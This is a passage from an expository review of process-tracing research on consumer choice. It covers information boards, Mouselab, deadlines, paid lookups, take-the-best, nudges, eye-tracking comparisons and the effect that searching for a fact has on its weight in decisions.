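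The shoppers also rated about nine attributes as very or extremely important, but opened only about five. Smyth suggests that people may not do what they say, or that the attributes may overlap, so that someone who has read the sugar content, for example, doesn't need the calories. In Smyth's own study of toothpaste, people compared attributes in pairs and said which mattered more. Their answers accurately predicted the order in which they opened attributes on a board two weeks later. Stated importance may therefore be a better guide to which attributes people open first than to how many they open.

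Jacoby, Chestnut and Fisher (1978) found the same concentration. People given 35 attributes again opened 2 percent of the available information, and their lookups clustered on six attributes. They opened more when the product mattered to them and when they wanted the best option rather than an acceptable one.

### More products and more elimination

Eliminating options saves a shopper more effort when there are many products. Suppose someone is looking for an apartment and can find out eight facts about each. Reading everything takes 16 lookups for two apartments and 96 for twelve. Checking all twelve rents, then reading the other seven facts about only the three cheapest apartments, takes 33.

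John Payne's 1976 study of apartment choice found that people choosing between two apartments used compensatory rules, while people with more apartments to choose from used rules such as elimination by aspects. This pattern held for 17 of 18 participants, but for only 14 of 25 in Payne and Braunstein's 1978 study of gambles.

Adding attributes had less effect than adding alternatives. In the apartment study, Payne found no sign that more attributes changed the rule people used. Olshavsky reported the same in 1979, but also found that people became more selective about which attributes they considered.

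Search also tends to become more attribute-wise as alternatives are added, but Payne describes this effect as weaker than the change of rule. It is also easy to overestimate, because the board's shape affects Payne's index. With eight attributes, going from two apartments to twelve lowers the average index from +0.75 to −0.22 even when cards are opened at random. Payne's participants also thought aloud, so the evidence that they changed rules doesn't depend on the index alone.

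### The layout steers the search

James Bettman had studied the order of lookups with Jacoby in 1976. The following year, he and Pradeep Kakkar published an experiment on how the display affects that order. People mostly followed the layout. When the display encouraged them to read one brand at a time, as supermarket shelves do, they searched more alternative-wise, looking up several attributes of one brand before moving to the next.

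In a 1977 study, Russo found that supermarket shoppers made more use of unit prices when a list brought the prices together. To compare unit prices on a shelf, a shopper has to walk along it and remember each one, whereas a list shows them all in one place. Payne connects such findings with psychologist Paul Slovic's proposal that people tend to use information in the form in which they see it because rearranging it takes effort.

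Inferring a decision rule from the direction of search is complicated, because alternative-wise search may reflect how the shelf is arranged as much as how the shopper decides. A table with both row and column labels makes it fairly easy to search in either direction, but a board can also force one of them. On a board that Jacoby, Szybillo and Busato-Schach described in 1977, people pulled a strip that uncovered one attribute for every brand at once, so all search on it was attribute-wise.

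### Brand name as a substitute for other facts

The strip board was meant to test whether a brand name can stand in for many other attributes. Jacoby's group took this idea from George Miller's 1956 work on chunking, the grouping of several items into one unit of memory. A shopper who sees a familiar name may recall the product's taste, quality and usual price without looking them up. If so, people should look up fewer attributes when they can see the name.

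In one experiment, 84 female students chose among 4, 8 or 12 real brands. Half of them could open any of 18 attributes, including the brand name and the manufacturer's name. The other half had the same board without those two. As predicted, the students who could open the names opened less information. They did so even though they had two more attributes available, which makes the result more convincing. They also opened the brand name more often than the price.

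Smyth found the opposite in New Zealand. People opened more cells on a toothpaste board with eight attributes, including the two names, than on a board with only the other six. Smyth nevertheless took this as evidence of chunking. The total number of lookups can't test the idea if both fewer and more lookups count as support.

Jacoby and Smyth also counted brand-name lookups differently. In Jacoby's experiment, a single pull uncovered the names of all the brands. Smyth's participants opened one cell at a time, and they opened brand names more than any other attribute, which could itself have raised their total. The larger board may have raised it too, since a person who opens the same share of any board would make a third more lookups with eight attributes than with six. It would be fairer to count only lookups of the six attributes that both groups could open.

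Smyth has better evidence of the influence of a toothpaste's name. When people couldn't see the name, price per gram became the attribute they opened most, and they chose different toothpastes. This suggests that the name affected what people bought as well as which attributes they inspected.

The brand name's role is less clear. The twelve people who chose a cereal without opening anything may have trusted a famous brand, using its name as a surface cue, or they may have picked the cereal they ate every morning, whose name reminded them of its real attribute values. Jacoby, Chestnut and Fisher found that brand-loyal people opened less information, which fits both explanations.

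A sales ranking is less ambiguous, because shoppers can't use it to recall how much fibre a cereal contains. In *The use of specific attributes and overall evaluations in consumer choice behavior*, Makhijani added a sales ranking to a board of six cereals and six attributes to study when shoppers rely on the rule that the best-selling brand must be the best.

### Six weeks of choosing bread

Most board experiments record a single session, but people buy groceries repeatedly. Lehmann and Moore had participants choose among five health breads once a week for six weeks and eat the bread they chose. The number of lookups fell significantly from each week to the next.

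In the fourth week, the researchers introduced a new bread. The total number of lookups didn't increase, but people shifted most of their search to the new bread. When the researchers announced a price cut on one bread, the total again didn't increase, but people looked more at that bread and at the prices of the others, which they would need to judge whether the reduced price was good.

Boredom with the board may explain some of the weekly decline, but it wouldn't explain why people turned to the new bread or checked rival prices. They seem to have been looking for what they didn't yet know. A researcher who saw only the sixth week might conclude that hardly any attribute mattered, when people had already read about the breads and tasted some of them.

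### Expertise and the decision to stop

However, knowledge doesn't always reduce search. Jacoby, Chestnut and Fisher found that people who had bought a type of product before often looked at more information about it, although people loyal to one brand looked at less. Experienced buyers may know which questions to ask and understand the answers more easily, while loyal buyers have less reason to search.

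Experts also adapt to the size of the board. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity*, a study of loan officers at banks, found that they changed their strategies with the size of the task and the similarity of the alternatives, although such professionals might have been expected to follow a fixed routine.

In *Product Expertise*, Boyle and Saad (2011) tested the effect of knowledge directly. They recruited business students who knew little about cameras, then gave some of them a crash course on camera features and had the others study all-terrain bicycles. The final sample had 32 trained "experts" and 29 novices. The experts were really informed beginners, averaging 10.6 out of 20 on a later test of camera knowledge, compared with 4.8 for the novices.

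Each student then chose between two cameras in 15 successive pairs, the first of which was for practice. The board listed 25 attributes but no brand names, and each lookup showed the values for both cameras. After every lookup, the students said how confident they were in the camera that was ahead. They could then choose a camera, reject both or open another attribute.

Boyle and Saad were interested in two rules for when a buyer stops looking up attributes. Under a threshold rule, the buyer keeps a running total of the differences between two cameras and stops when one has a large enough lead. If the required lead is 4 points and camera A leads by 2 on price and 2 on zoom, the buyer stops after two lookups. If A leads by 1 on price but trails by 1 on zoom, the buyer continues. Under a core-attributes rule, the buyer opens a fixed list of attributes, such as price, zoom and weight, for both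 pairs of cameras. The number of lookups depends on the pair under the threshold rule, but hardly at all under the core-attributes rule.

The core list can be short. In a 1996 study by Saad and Russo, people looking for an apartment checked only 6 of 25 available facts, according to *how much information*. In the camera study, Boyle and Saad scored each student from 0 (opened attributes at random) to 100 (opened the same ones every time). Experts averaged 81 and novices 71. About 84 percent of experts scored above 75, compared with 59 percent of novices.

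The experts also opened slightly more attributes, 13.3 against 11.1 on average. This difference is less certain than it looks, because each student made 14 choices and the statistical test treated them all as independent. A student who habitually searched thoroughly would count 14 times. The consistency scores don't have this problem, since each student has only one.

The experts rejected both cameras in 7.6 percent of choices, compared with 2.2 percent for the novices. Some pairs were designed to be unattractive, and someone who knows what a good camera offers can more easily tell that neither is worth buying.

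The extra knowledge didn't make the experts more confident overall. Novices' confidence fell by about half a percentage point for each additional attribute they inspected, while the experts' stayed level. Boyle and Saad suggest that shops could make inexperienced buyers more confident by showing them less information. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the students decided when to stop searching. If two cameras were hard to tell apart, a novice would probably search longer and also end up less sure, even if the additional facts didn't lower their confidence.

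## Computer experiments with time limits and priced lookups

People using the card boards could usually take as long as they liked, and they paid nothing for a lookup. On a computer, an experimenter can set a deadline or charge for each box people open, and then see how this changes the way they search.

### What a deadline does to each rule

Payne and colleagues first used their simulation to find out which decision rules a deadline impairs most. They capped the number of elementary operations at 150, 100 or 50. If the operations ran out during weighted adding or equal weighting, the program chose the best option so far. If they ran out during lexicographic choice, elimination or satisficing, it picked at random from the options it had not yet rejected.

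The example of the three headphones shows why some rules work better than others under a time limit. Suppose a buyer has time for only 13 operations. Elimination with a cutoff of 4 takes exactly 13 and ends with B, the best pair. A buyer using weighted adding needs 11 operations to calculate A's total of 32, has no time to score the others, and takes A, the worst of the three.

The table shows relative accuracy in the simulation, where 1 is the best choice and 0 is a random pick. The weights here were very uneven, and the boards could include dominated options.

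| Rule | 150 operations | 100 operations | 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Equal weighting | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic choice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Satisficing | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

With only 50 operations, elimination came first or tied for first on three of the four kinds of board. The exception was boards with similar weights and some dominated options, where equal weighting scored 0.72. Payne and colleagues concluded that someone very short of time should learn at least a little about every option, even if that means knowing none of them well.

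The random pick may make lexicographic choice look worse than it is. A person who had compared half the batteries before time ran out would probably take the best of those rather than a pair they had never looked at.

### Fifteen seconds to choose

To see whether people adapt in the same way, Payne and colleagues also set deadlines in their two experiments on gambles. In the first, 16 Duke University students chose among four gambles on each Mouselab board. Every gamble had four possible payoffs, between one cent and $9.99. The four outcomes had the same probabilities for every gamble on a board, so the outcomes correspond to attributes and their probabilities to weights. The top row of boxes hid the probabilities, and the four rows below hid the payoffs. Students chose a gamble by moving the pointer to one of four boxes at the bottom of the screen and pressing a button.

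After some practice, each student worked through 20 sets of gambles twice, once without a time limit and once with 15 seconds, all in random order. During the timed problems, a clock in the corner of the screen slowly disappeared, and when it was gone the computer beeped and the student could open no more boxes. The limit was severe, because people in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds without one. At the end, the computer picked one problem at random and played the chosen gamble for real money.

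The ten students in the second experiment did the same task with a limit of 25 seconds. The table compares the two groups.

| | 16 students, no limit | Same students, 15 seconds | 10 students, no limit | Same students, 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings per problem | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per opening | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
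| Payne's index | −0.22 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both groups read faster. Under the 15-second limit, students also spent a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome and on the probabilities, which showed them the payoffs that mattered most. Under the 25-second limit, the shift towards the most likely outcome was smaller and not quite statistically significant, and the share of time spent on probabilities didn't change.

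Only the 15-second group showed signs of changing their decision rule. Their search became slightly more attribute-wise, and they divided their time less evenly among the attributes, as people using elimination or lexicographic choice would.

Payne and colleagues suggested that people facing a deadline first speed up, then filter out the less important facts, and change their decision rule only if that still isn't enough. The number of times students opened boxes makes this plausible. The board had 20 boxes, so students without a time limit must have reread many of them. With 25 seconds they could still open every box once, but with 15 seconds they left at least three closed on average.

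But the evidence for the last step is weak. The index moved by only 0.06, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. No student faced both deadlines, so the order of the steps comes from comparing two small groups whose search already differed without a time limit. A better test would give the same people a range of deadlines and record the deadline at which each change first appears.

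The deadline changed the index much less than unequal weights did. In the 15-second experiment, unequal weights also raised the share of time spent on the most likely outcome from 34 to 44 percent and reduced openings per problem from 28.9 to 23.8, mostly in the problems without a time limit.

With practice, the students got better at choosing quickly. In the first 20 problems, their relative accuracy was 0.63 without a time limit and 0.33 with a 15-second limit. In the last 20, it was 0.61 without the limit and 0.63 with it, so the deadline no longer reduced their accuracy. A researcher who tested each person only a few times would have seen mostly the poor early choices.

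### Buying one clue at a time

A deadline puts time pressure on all lookups, while charging for each one makes it easier to test the take-the-best rule. Anyone who buys clues out of order of reliability, or buys another after finding one that separates the two options, has broken the rule.

In 2000, the psychologist Arndt Bröder ran an experiment in which participants played stockbrokers and predicted which of two companies' shares would be more profitable. *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, by Newell and Shanks, describes and extends this experiment. Participants could buy up to four yes-or-no facts about the companies, such as whether each was well established. Bröder told them how reliable each fact was and made them buy the most reliable one first. About 65 percent of participants fitted the take-the-best strategy when facts were expensive, compared with about 15 percent when facts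 were cheap or free.

Bröder classified people by fitting a regression to their choices, whereas Newell and Shanks looked directly at which facts people bought and let them buy the facts in any order. After 60 practice choices with all the facts in view, each person made 120 choices in which every fact cost 1p. A correct prediction earned 5p or 10p.

In the first two experiments, chance partly determined which share won, so even a share with four favourable facts sometimes lost. In the third, the share with the better facts always won. Newell and Shanks told participants in the last two experiments which facts were most useful.

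| Experiment | People | Prize | Facts bought per choice | Choices with extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance involved, no ranking given | 8 | 10p | 2.54 | 64% |
| Chance involved, no ranking given | 8 | 5p | 1.36 | 15% |
| Chance involved, ranking given | 12 | 5p | 2.39 | 44% |
| Better facts always win, ranking given | 24 | 5p | 1.95 | 25% |

The last column shows how often people bought another fact after finding one that separated the shares, leaving out choices in which they bought nothing. A higher relative price clearly reduced these extra purchases. Some people said they kept buying because the apparently better share sometimes lost, and one fact didn't make them confident enough. When Newell and Shanks removed chance from the task, extra purchases became less common but didn't disappear.

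People differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, only one of 16 people followed take-the-best throughout, because most didn't learn which facts were most reliable. Newell and Shanks report that six of the eight people with the 5p prize bought extra facts in less than 20 percent of choices, but their individual results show only four who did.

In the last experiment, 75 percent of people reportedly followed take-the-best. That figure matches 12 of the 16 people who bought facts in the right order, including one who bought nothing in 86 percent of choices. Of all 24 participants, 11 both searched in the right order and usually stopped at the first deciding fact. The rule describes many people under favourable conditions, but far from everyone.

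### When a lookup is worth its price

Take-the-best tells people when to stop, but it takes no account of what a fact costs. The best possible search does. A person should open a cell only if the expected improvement in the choice is greater than the price:

value of a lookup = expected value of the best choice after looking − value of the best choice now

In the share task with a 5p prize and some chance involved, someone who buys nothing is right half the time, so the choice is worth 2.5p. The most reliable fact differs between the two shares about half the time, and when it does, it points to the winner 80 percent of the time. Buying it raises the chance of being right by 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.15, which is worth 0.75p. The fact costs 1p, so it isn't worth buying, and neither are the other facts, which are less reliable. With a 10p prize, the most reliable fact is worth 1.5p, so buying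 it makes sense.

Take-the-best is therefore a poor standard for the 5p tasks that involved chance. In the experiment with the ranking, people were right 72.5 percent of the time and bought 2.39 facts per choice, so they earned about 1.2p per choice after paying for the facts. They would have earned twice as much by guessing. In the earlier experiment, one person with the 5p prize bought nothing in 68 percent of choices and another bought nothing in 81 percent. These two did not follow take-the-best but were closer to the most profitable policy than those who did, although they may just have given up on the facts.

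Newell and Shanks calculate that when the better facts always outweigh the others, take-the-best would earn £3.50 over 120 choices, compared with £3.00 for guessing and £1.20 for buying every fact. One participant who bought every fact earned £0.75, while another who never bought an extra one earned £3.47 with about the same accuracy.

The same trade-off appears in a small study by Rastgoo Sisakht, Mousavi and colleagues (2019), *Choice Quality as a Function of Decision Accuracy and Search Cost*. In a game about choosing a marriage partner for a fictional man, 17 men in Iran paid to open boxes and paid for the time they took. They opened 42 percent of the boxes and chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Those who opened more boxes chose correctly more often but also paid more, and their final earnings were almost unrelated to how many boxes they opened.

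### Looking one step ahead

The calculation gets harder when one lookup can lead to another. In *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues tested whether people plan such sequences or treat each lookup as if it were their last. In one of their games, a player could take a sure $1 or investigate two uncertain prizes. One prize had a 9 percent chance of being worth $21, the other had a 76 percent chance of being worth $10, and otherwise they were worth nothing. Players paid $1 to find out what a prize was worth, and they could claim a prize only if they knew it was worth something.

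A short-sighted player compares the gain from a single check:

- favourite: 0.76 × ($10 − $1) − $1 = $5.84
- long shot: 0.09 × ($21 − $1) − $1 = $0.80

This player checks the favourite first. A player who works out the whole sequence gets a different answer:

- long shot first: −$1 + 0.09 × $21 + 0.91 × (−$1 + 0.76 × $10 + 0.24 × $1) = $7.11
- favourite first: −$1 + 0.76 × $10 + 0.24 × (−$1 + 0.09 × $21 + 0.91 × $1) = $7.03

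Starting with the long shot is better because the favourite remains available if the long shot fails. Someone who starts with the favourite and wins will take the $10 and stop, since checking the long shot would then cost $1 for an expected gain of only 0.09 × $11 = $0.99.

John Gittins and Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 how to find the best order without comparing every sequence. For each prize *V* with winning probability *p* and checking cost *c*, the player calculates *V* − *c*/*p*, the sure payment that would make checking the prize only just worthwhile. This is $9.89 for the long shot and $8.68 for the favourite. The player checks prizes in descending order of this number, and stops on finding a winner worth more than the number for any remaining prize.

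Gabaix and colleagues had 129 Harvard students play ten such games. In five of them, the short-sighted rule and the best search give different first moves. On average, 63 percent of first moves in these five games followed the short-sighted rule and 34 percent followed the best search. In the other five, where both give the same first move, 74 percent of first moves matched it.

The students had little reason to plan further ahead. In the game above, the better order is worth only 8 cents more, and in the other four games where the rules differ, the difference is between 2 and 10 cents. The short-sighted rule also always leads to the prize with the larger *p* × *V*, the chance of winning multiplied by the amount. The first moves therefore can't show whether students weighed the benefit of a check against its cost or just investigated the prize with the higher average payoff.

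### A table too large for perfect search

Gabaix and colleagues ran a second experiment that was more like shopping. On each board, eight rows stood for products and ten columns stood for attributes. Each cell contained a gain or loss in cents, and students received the total of the row they chose. They could see the first column but had to click to open any of the other 72 cells, one at a time. The values varied most on the left and least on the right, so the cells on the left usually mattered more.

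The researchers could not calculate the best possible search for a board this large, but they could calculate the short-sighted one. Suppose the expected total of a row differs from that of its best rival by *x*, and opening some more of its cells would shift that total by a typical amount σ (its standard deviation). The expected benefit of opening them is

*w* = σφ(*x*/σ) − |*x*|Φ(−|*x*|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. In one example, a row is 51 cents behind the leader and its next three cells have a combined σ of 63.2 cents. The benefit is 7.5 cents, or 2.5 cents per cell. If the row were only 10 cents behind, the benefit would be about 20 cents, because good news would be much more likely to change the choice. The short-sighted searcher opens the cells with the highest benefit per cell, then calculates again.

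All 388 students played 12 games, each with its own time limit of 10 to 49 seconds. They also had 25 minutes to divide among as many further games as they liked, and in these they opened 26 cells per game on average. The model predicted about 16 when the researchers estimated the value of a student's time from the advertised pay. Students would have earned more by searching less and playing more games.

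The model was better at predicting which games would get the most attention. Across 160 boards, the correlation between the predicted and actual number of openings was 0.66. It was close to zero for versions of satisficing, in which a person stops at the first row above a fixed total, and −0.39 for elimination by aspects. Students were also more likely to stop when the expected benefit of another look was low, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But they also tended to stop after opening many cells, whether or not more searching would have been worthwhile.

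Final choices were much less informative. In the games with separate time limits, the model's choices matched the students' 54 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for reading the board column by column and 53 percent for reading it row by row. The choices alone would have given a researcher little reason to prefer any of the three.

The model did less well at predicting which rows students opened in those games. Students looked at two or three cells even in rows that started far behind, where the model predicted one at most. When they opened a new cell in a row, they chose the leftmost closed one about nine times in ten. The model predicts this because those cells vary most, but the match is weaker evidence for the model because people who read from left to right would do the same anyway.

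People may also be able to unlearn short-sighted search. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, describe a version of Mouselab in which people plan a three-step route and pay $1 to see the gain or loss at any stop. The amounts vary most at the final stops, so those are usually the ones worth checking. One participant began by checking the nearest stops and later switched to the final ones. Researchers can record this kind of learning by using repeated boards with a fee per click, but not by observing a single purchase.

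### Defaults, suggestions and cheaper cells

A shop can change the value of a lookup without changing its products, for example by preselecting one or making some facts easier to find. In *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths study such changes, called nudges, by having people choose among baskets of prizes and pay to uncover what is in them. They model a chooser who weighs the cost of each lookup against the better choice it might lead to.

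In a made-up example, a chooser picks between two baskets, each equally likely to be worth 40 or 60 points. Looking inside one costs 4 points. Without looking, the chooser can expect 50 points. Looking in basket A has a 50 percent chance of revealing 60 points, which is 10 more than the chooser expects from basket B. The look therefore adds 5 points on average, which is more than it costs, so the chooser looks.

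If A is the default and the chooser believes that defaults are worth 60 points 80 percent of the time, A's expected value rises to 56. Looking in A is worth 2 points, because there is a 20 percent chance of finding out that B is the better bet. Looking in B is also worth 2 points, because there is a 50 percent chance that B beats A's expected value by 4. Neither look is worth the 4 points it requires, so the chooser takes A without opening anything.

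The chooser stops searching because the default changes what they expect. This is sensible if defaults really are better. If the shop picked A at random, the chooser has relied on a surface cue, although in this example they end up only 1 point worse off on average than if they had looked.

The effect of a suggestion depends on when it arrives. Suppose a shop offers a third basket and reveals that it is worth 56 points. A chooser who hasn't looked at anything will take it, since a look is worth only 2 points, but one who has already found 60 points in basket A will ignore it.

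Cheaper cells have the opposite effect to a default. If looking in A costs 1 point instead of 4, the chooser will check the default before accepting it. Lowering the price of only some cells also draws buyers towards them, so a buyer may look up a fact because it is easy to see rather than because it matters most.

### Seconds spent on money and carbon

Researchers still use boards without a price per lookup to study what people pay attention to. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, 2026) used MouselabWEB to compare how American Democrats and Republicans looked at money and carbon emissions. In each of the 25 choices analysed, one option paid a larger bonus but caused more emissions. Four boxes hid the two options' bonuses and emissions. The researchers carried out one randomly selected choice for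 real, using carbon emission certificates. They also varied the boxes' positions and had people start each choice from the centre of the screen, which reduced the influence of the layout.

They measured attention by dwell time, the number of seconds a person keeps a box open:

relative attention = (time on carbon − time on bonus) / (time on carbon + time on bonus)

The score runs from −1 for someone who looks only at the bonuses to +1 for someone who looks only at the emissions. A person who spends 1.2 seconds on emissions and 0.8 on bonuses scores +0.2. Among the 1,451 people in the analysis, Democrats scored 0.08 higher than Republicans on average, which means the share of viewing time they spent on emissions was 4 percentage points higher. The difference in choices was larger, with Democrats having about twice the odds of picking the lower-emission option.

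Attention to a fact does not directly measure its weight in the decision. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013) found that how often people opened a box had little to do with the weight they gave its contents and depended more on how similar the gambles were. Democrats and Republicans saw essentially the same pairs of options, so similarity is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But similarity could still mislead someone who compared the time spent on carbon with the time spent on bonuses and assumed that people spent longer on the fact that mattered more to them.

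## Whether hiding information changes the decision

Researchers who use boards assume that people search closed cells much as they would read an open table, but critics doubt this. Opening a cell takes longer than glancing at a number, and a buyer who finds reopening cells tedious may compare less or settle for a simpler decision rule. In that case, the closed cells would have caused some of the behaviour in the log.

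### Mouse movements and eye movements

In 1996, Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson (a researcher on the 1986 Mouselab study) tested whether hiding information changes decisions. They gave people similar choices among apartments and gambles, both with closed cells in Mouselab and with open cells while recording eye movements. They found significant differences on ten measures, including what people chose. With Mouselab, people needed more time to take in the information and searched more systematically. With open cells, they looked at cells more times in total and returned to them more often, but saw a smaller share of the table. They also chose more accurately between gambles with open cells, especially when the problems were demanding.

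The difference in choices is the most serious of these, because if closed cells change what people choose, the researcher is studying a somewhat different decision from the one people make in an ordinary shop. The researcher could still learn how people decide in a shop if closed cells only slowed them down.

Reisen and colleagues found a smaller effect in their second experiment. They had 27 students choose among four phones or decline all four. The cells were closed in one half of the experiment and open in the other. The search figures below cover 20 of the students, because the eye tracker did not work properly for the other seven.

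| | Mouselab | Open cells with eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per choice | 36.7 | 20.4 |
| Looks at cells, including repeats | 22.4 | 41.8 |
| Share of looks that were repeats | 27% | 57% |
| Share of the board seen at least once | 59% | 63% |

Closed cells mainly made students reread less. Students searched in about the same direction on both displays, and they declined all four phones in 31 percent of choices on one display and 30 percent on the other.

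Students saw half of the choices from the first display again on the second, and they gave the same answer 73 percent of the time. The researchers never repeated a choice on the same display, so they could not tell how many of the other answers changed because of the display and how many would have changed anyway.

### Weighing many facts at once

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, argue that Mouselab, rather than the limits of the human mind, may be why studies usually find that people with little time ignore some of the facts. They ran one experiment with all the information in view and another with the standard Mouselab program under different time limits. They concluded that people can apply weighted adding extremely quickly when nothing restricts their search. A third experiment, with more complex problems, led to the same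 conclusion.

In the model Glöckner and Betsch favour, the facts and the options form a network. Each fact strengthens the options it supports, and this support spreads through the network until one option is clearly ahead. The result resembles a weighted total, but people reach it with little conscious effort and without doing a dozen multiplications in their heads. If this model is right, counts of elementary operations greatly overstate how hard weighted adding is when all the facts are visible.

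Hiding information may have changed the decisions in the deadline experiments by Payne and colleagues. Students given 15 seconds typically left some boxes closed, so they could not have weighed every payoff and probability, no matter how quickly they could combine them.

However, weighing every attribute takes effort even when nothing is hidden. In later experiments with all the information in view, people used noncompensatory rules more often when there were more attributes. Those who still used a compensatory rule with eight attributes were rather slow and made many errors.

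If a person uses a simple rule on a closed board, that is weak evidence that they couldn't have weighed more facts. It is better evidence of how people choose when each fact takes some effort to find, as in a shop that puts specifications on separate pages.

### Opening cells with the eyes

Mouselab differs from an open table in two ways, since it hides what is in the cells and makes people move a mouse to see it. To separate the effects of these differences, Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011), in *Decision moving window*, built a board on which a cell opens when a person looks at it and closes when the person looks away.

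One study used a forecasting task. In each of 30 tables, people were given four yes-or-no facts about three unnamed films, such as whether the film had a star or a big budget, and judged which film had earned the most. Nineteen people saw the whole table uncovered, 22 opened cells by looking at them and 30 opened them with a mouse.

| | Open cells | Closed cells, opened by gaze | Closed cells, opened by mouse |
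|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at cells per table | 42 | 49 | 20 |
| Seconds per look | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Share of looks that were repeats | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| Share of cells seen at least once | 77% | 97% | 93% |
| Payne's index | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The first two columns show that when the cells were closed, people looked about as often as before, but they saw almost every cell and searched more systematically. The last two columns show that using the mouse more than halved the number of looks and made each one longer, but hardly changed the direction of search.

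The index values show a preference for reading one film at a time only when the cells are closed. The table has the same shape as the headphone board, where random search already averages +0.2, so the value for the open table does not show a preference. Franco-Watkins and Johnson nevertheless read all three values as showing one. A researcher who used only closed boards could easily mistake this preference for the way people normally compare products.

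Some of these differences may have other causes. The people who opened cells by gaze came from a different university and had 20 seconds to look at each table. People viewing the open table could probably read some of the plus and minus signs in their peripheral vision, so they may have taken in more than 77 percent of the cells. The comparison covers only how people searched, so it can't show whether closed cells changed their answers.

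Mouse users also opened cells less often as the experiment went on, from 25 times per table in the first five tables to 15 in the last five, and the average opening shrank from 0.92 to 0.51 seconds. The two eye-tracking groups hardly changed. The mouse users may have become more practised or grown tired of opening boxes. Either way, a log from late in a long session would make them look more selective than they were at the start.

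### Findings that survive the change of method

Defenders of Mouselab can reply that some of its main findings also appear with open cells. One concerns an inconsistency in how people value gambles. An 84 percent chance of $20 and a 24 percent chance of $70 are both worth $16.80 on average. People choosing between two such gambles tend to take the one with the likelier prize, but when they price each gamble separately, they tend to put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

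In the 1980s, researchers using Mouselab found that people spent relatively more time on probabilities when choosing than when pricing. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, repeated the test with all the information visible, tracking the eyes of 24 people who each made 100 choices and set 100 prices. They found the same shift, with people looking more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when pricing. The information people looked at more in each task also seemed to carry more weight in that task.

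Mouselab can correctly show that attention moves from one attribute to another between tasks, even if it distorts the number of looks. Reisen and colleagues also defend it because it needs no calibration, works over the internet and records only the cells people deliberately open, whereas people's eyes may rest on a cell while they are thinking about something else.

### Searching for a fact gives it more weight

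Searching may change how people use what they find, even if they open the same cells they would have read anyway. In *The Mere Search Effect*, Kim and Hedgcock (2025) tested this with a series of preregistered experiments (they recorded their predictions and methods in advance).

In one experiment, 648 people compared two malaria drugs on five attributes. Half saw the complete table from the start. The other half saw a table without one drug's side effects, which they had to find by picking the right search terms from a list, and then saw the complete table too. Both groups had all the facts in view when they said which drug they preferred, so any difference had to come from what happened before.

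The table shows the results of this experiment and four others. Preferences are on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the strongest preference for the product named in the first column.

| Preference for | Searched attribute | Shown from the start | Found by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more expensive hotel | Total price | 3.83 | 3.30 |
| The more waterproof speaker | Waterproof rating | 2.89 | 3.26 |
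| The drug with worse side effects | Side effects | 3.85 | 3.34 |
| The same drug, second experiment | Side effects | 3.82 | 3.38 |
| The same drug, voluntary search | Side effects | 3.69 | 3.21 |

The searched attribute had more influence in every case, though the differences were modest, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Searching increased the influence of both favorable and unfavorable information about a product.

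Kim and Hedgcock propose that searching for an attribute makes it easier to remember when deciding, because people have to keep it in mind while they look for it. In a surprise memory test after the first drug experiment, 73 percent of those who had searched recalled the side effects, compared with 57 percent of the others. People who recalled them also liked the drug less. But the test came after the decision, so some people may have remembered the side effects because they had just used them to decide.

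Seeing the information later doesn't by itself explain the result. In the second drug experiment, a third group saw the table with the gap, then saw it filled in on the next page without having to search. They rated the drug with worse side effects at 4.52, so the side effects seem to have influenced this group the least. Some had apparently taken the gap to mean that the drug had no side effects, and still remembered it that way afterwards.

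Telling people to search for something may also suggest to them that it's important. In the voluntary version, people could skip the search, and only 267 of 585 looked up the side effects of both drugs. Kim and Hedgcock compared these 267 with everyone who had seen the full table from the start. The searchers had rated side effects as only slightly more important in an earlier survey, and the effect remained after adjusting for those ratings. Still, people who choose to search may care more about side effects in ways that a seven-point rating doesn't capture. Comparing everyone who was offered the search with everyone who wasn't would be safer.

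An experiment on meal kits tested the effect of having to search for information separately from the effect of choosing what to search for. People chose between two companies with different scores for nutritional disclosure. They picked the company with the better score 45 percent of the time when the scores were visible from the start, 55 percent when they were told to find the scores in a five-page document, and 62 percent when they could choose whether to look up those scores or another attribute. The last two figures were not significantly different.

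Kim and Hedgcock also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, with less convincing results. The same hotels scored about 0.4 points lower in reviews on Priceline and Booking.com, where guests had to click through to see the total price, than on Expedia, which showed it immediately. But the sites may attract different guests. The gap between Expedia and Booking.com was also smaller for hotels that charged resort fees (0.26 points) than for those that didn't (0.51), even though those fees are part of what the extra click reveals.

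The experiments make it harder to infer an attribute's importance from a log of lookups. A buyer may open the battery cell because battery life matters to them, but opening it may also make battery life matter more. The weights a researcher estimates from choices on a closed board may therefore differ from those the same buyer would apply to an open table.

The distortion is probably largest when only some facts are hidden. If every attribute is hidden in a cell, opening the cells adds a similar amount of weight to each, and their relative weights may hardly change. If the brand and price are visible but the warranty is hidden, the warranty gains weight among buyers who look for it. But a typical search in the drug experiments took 23 to 30 seconds, while a Mouselab box opens in a fraction of a second, so opening one box could have a much smaller effect.

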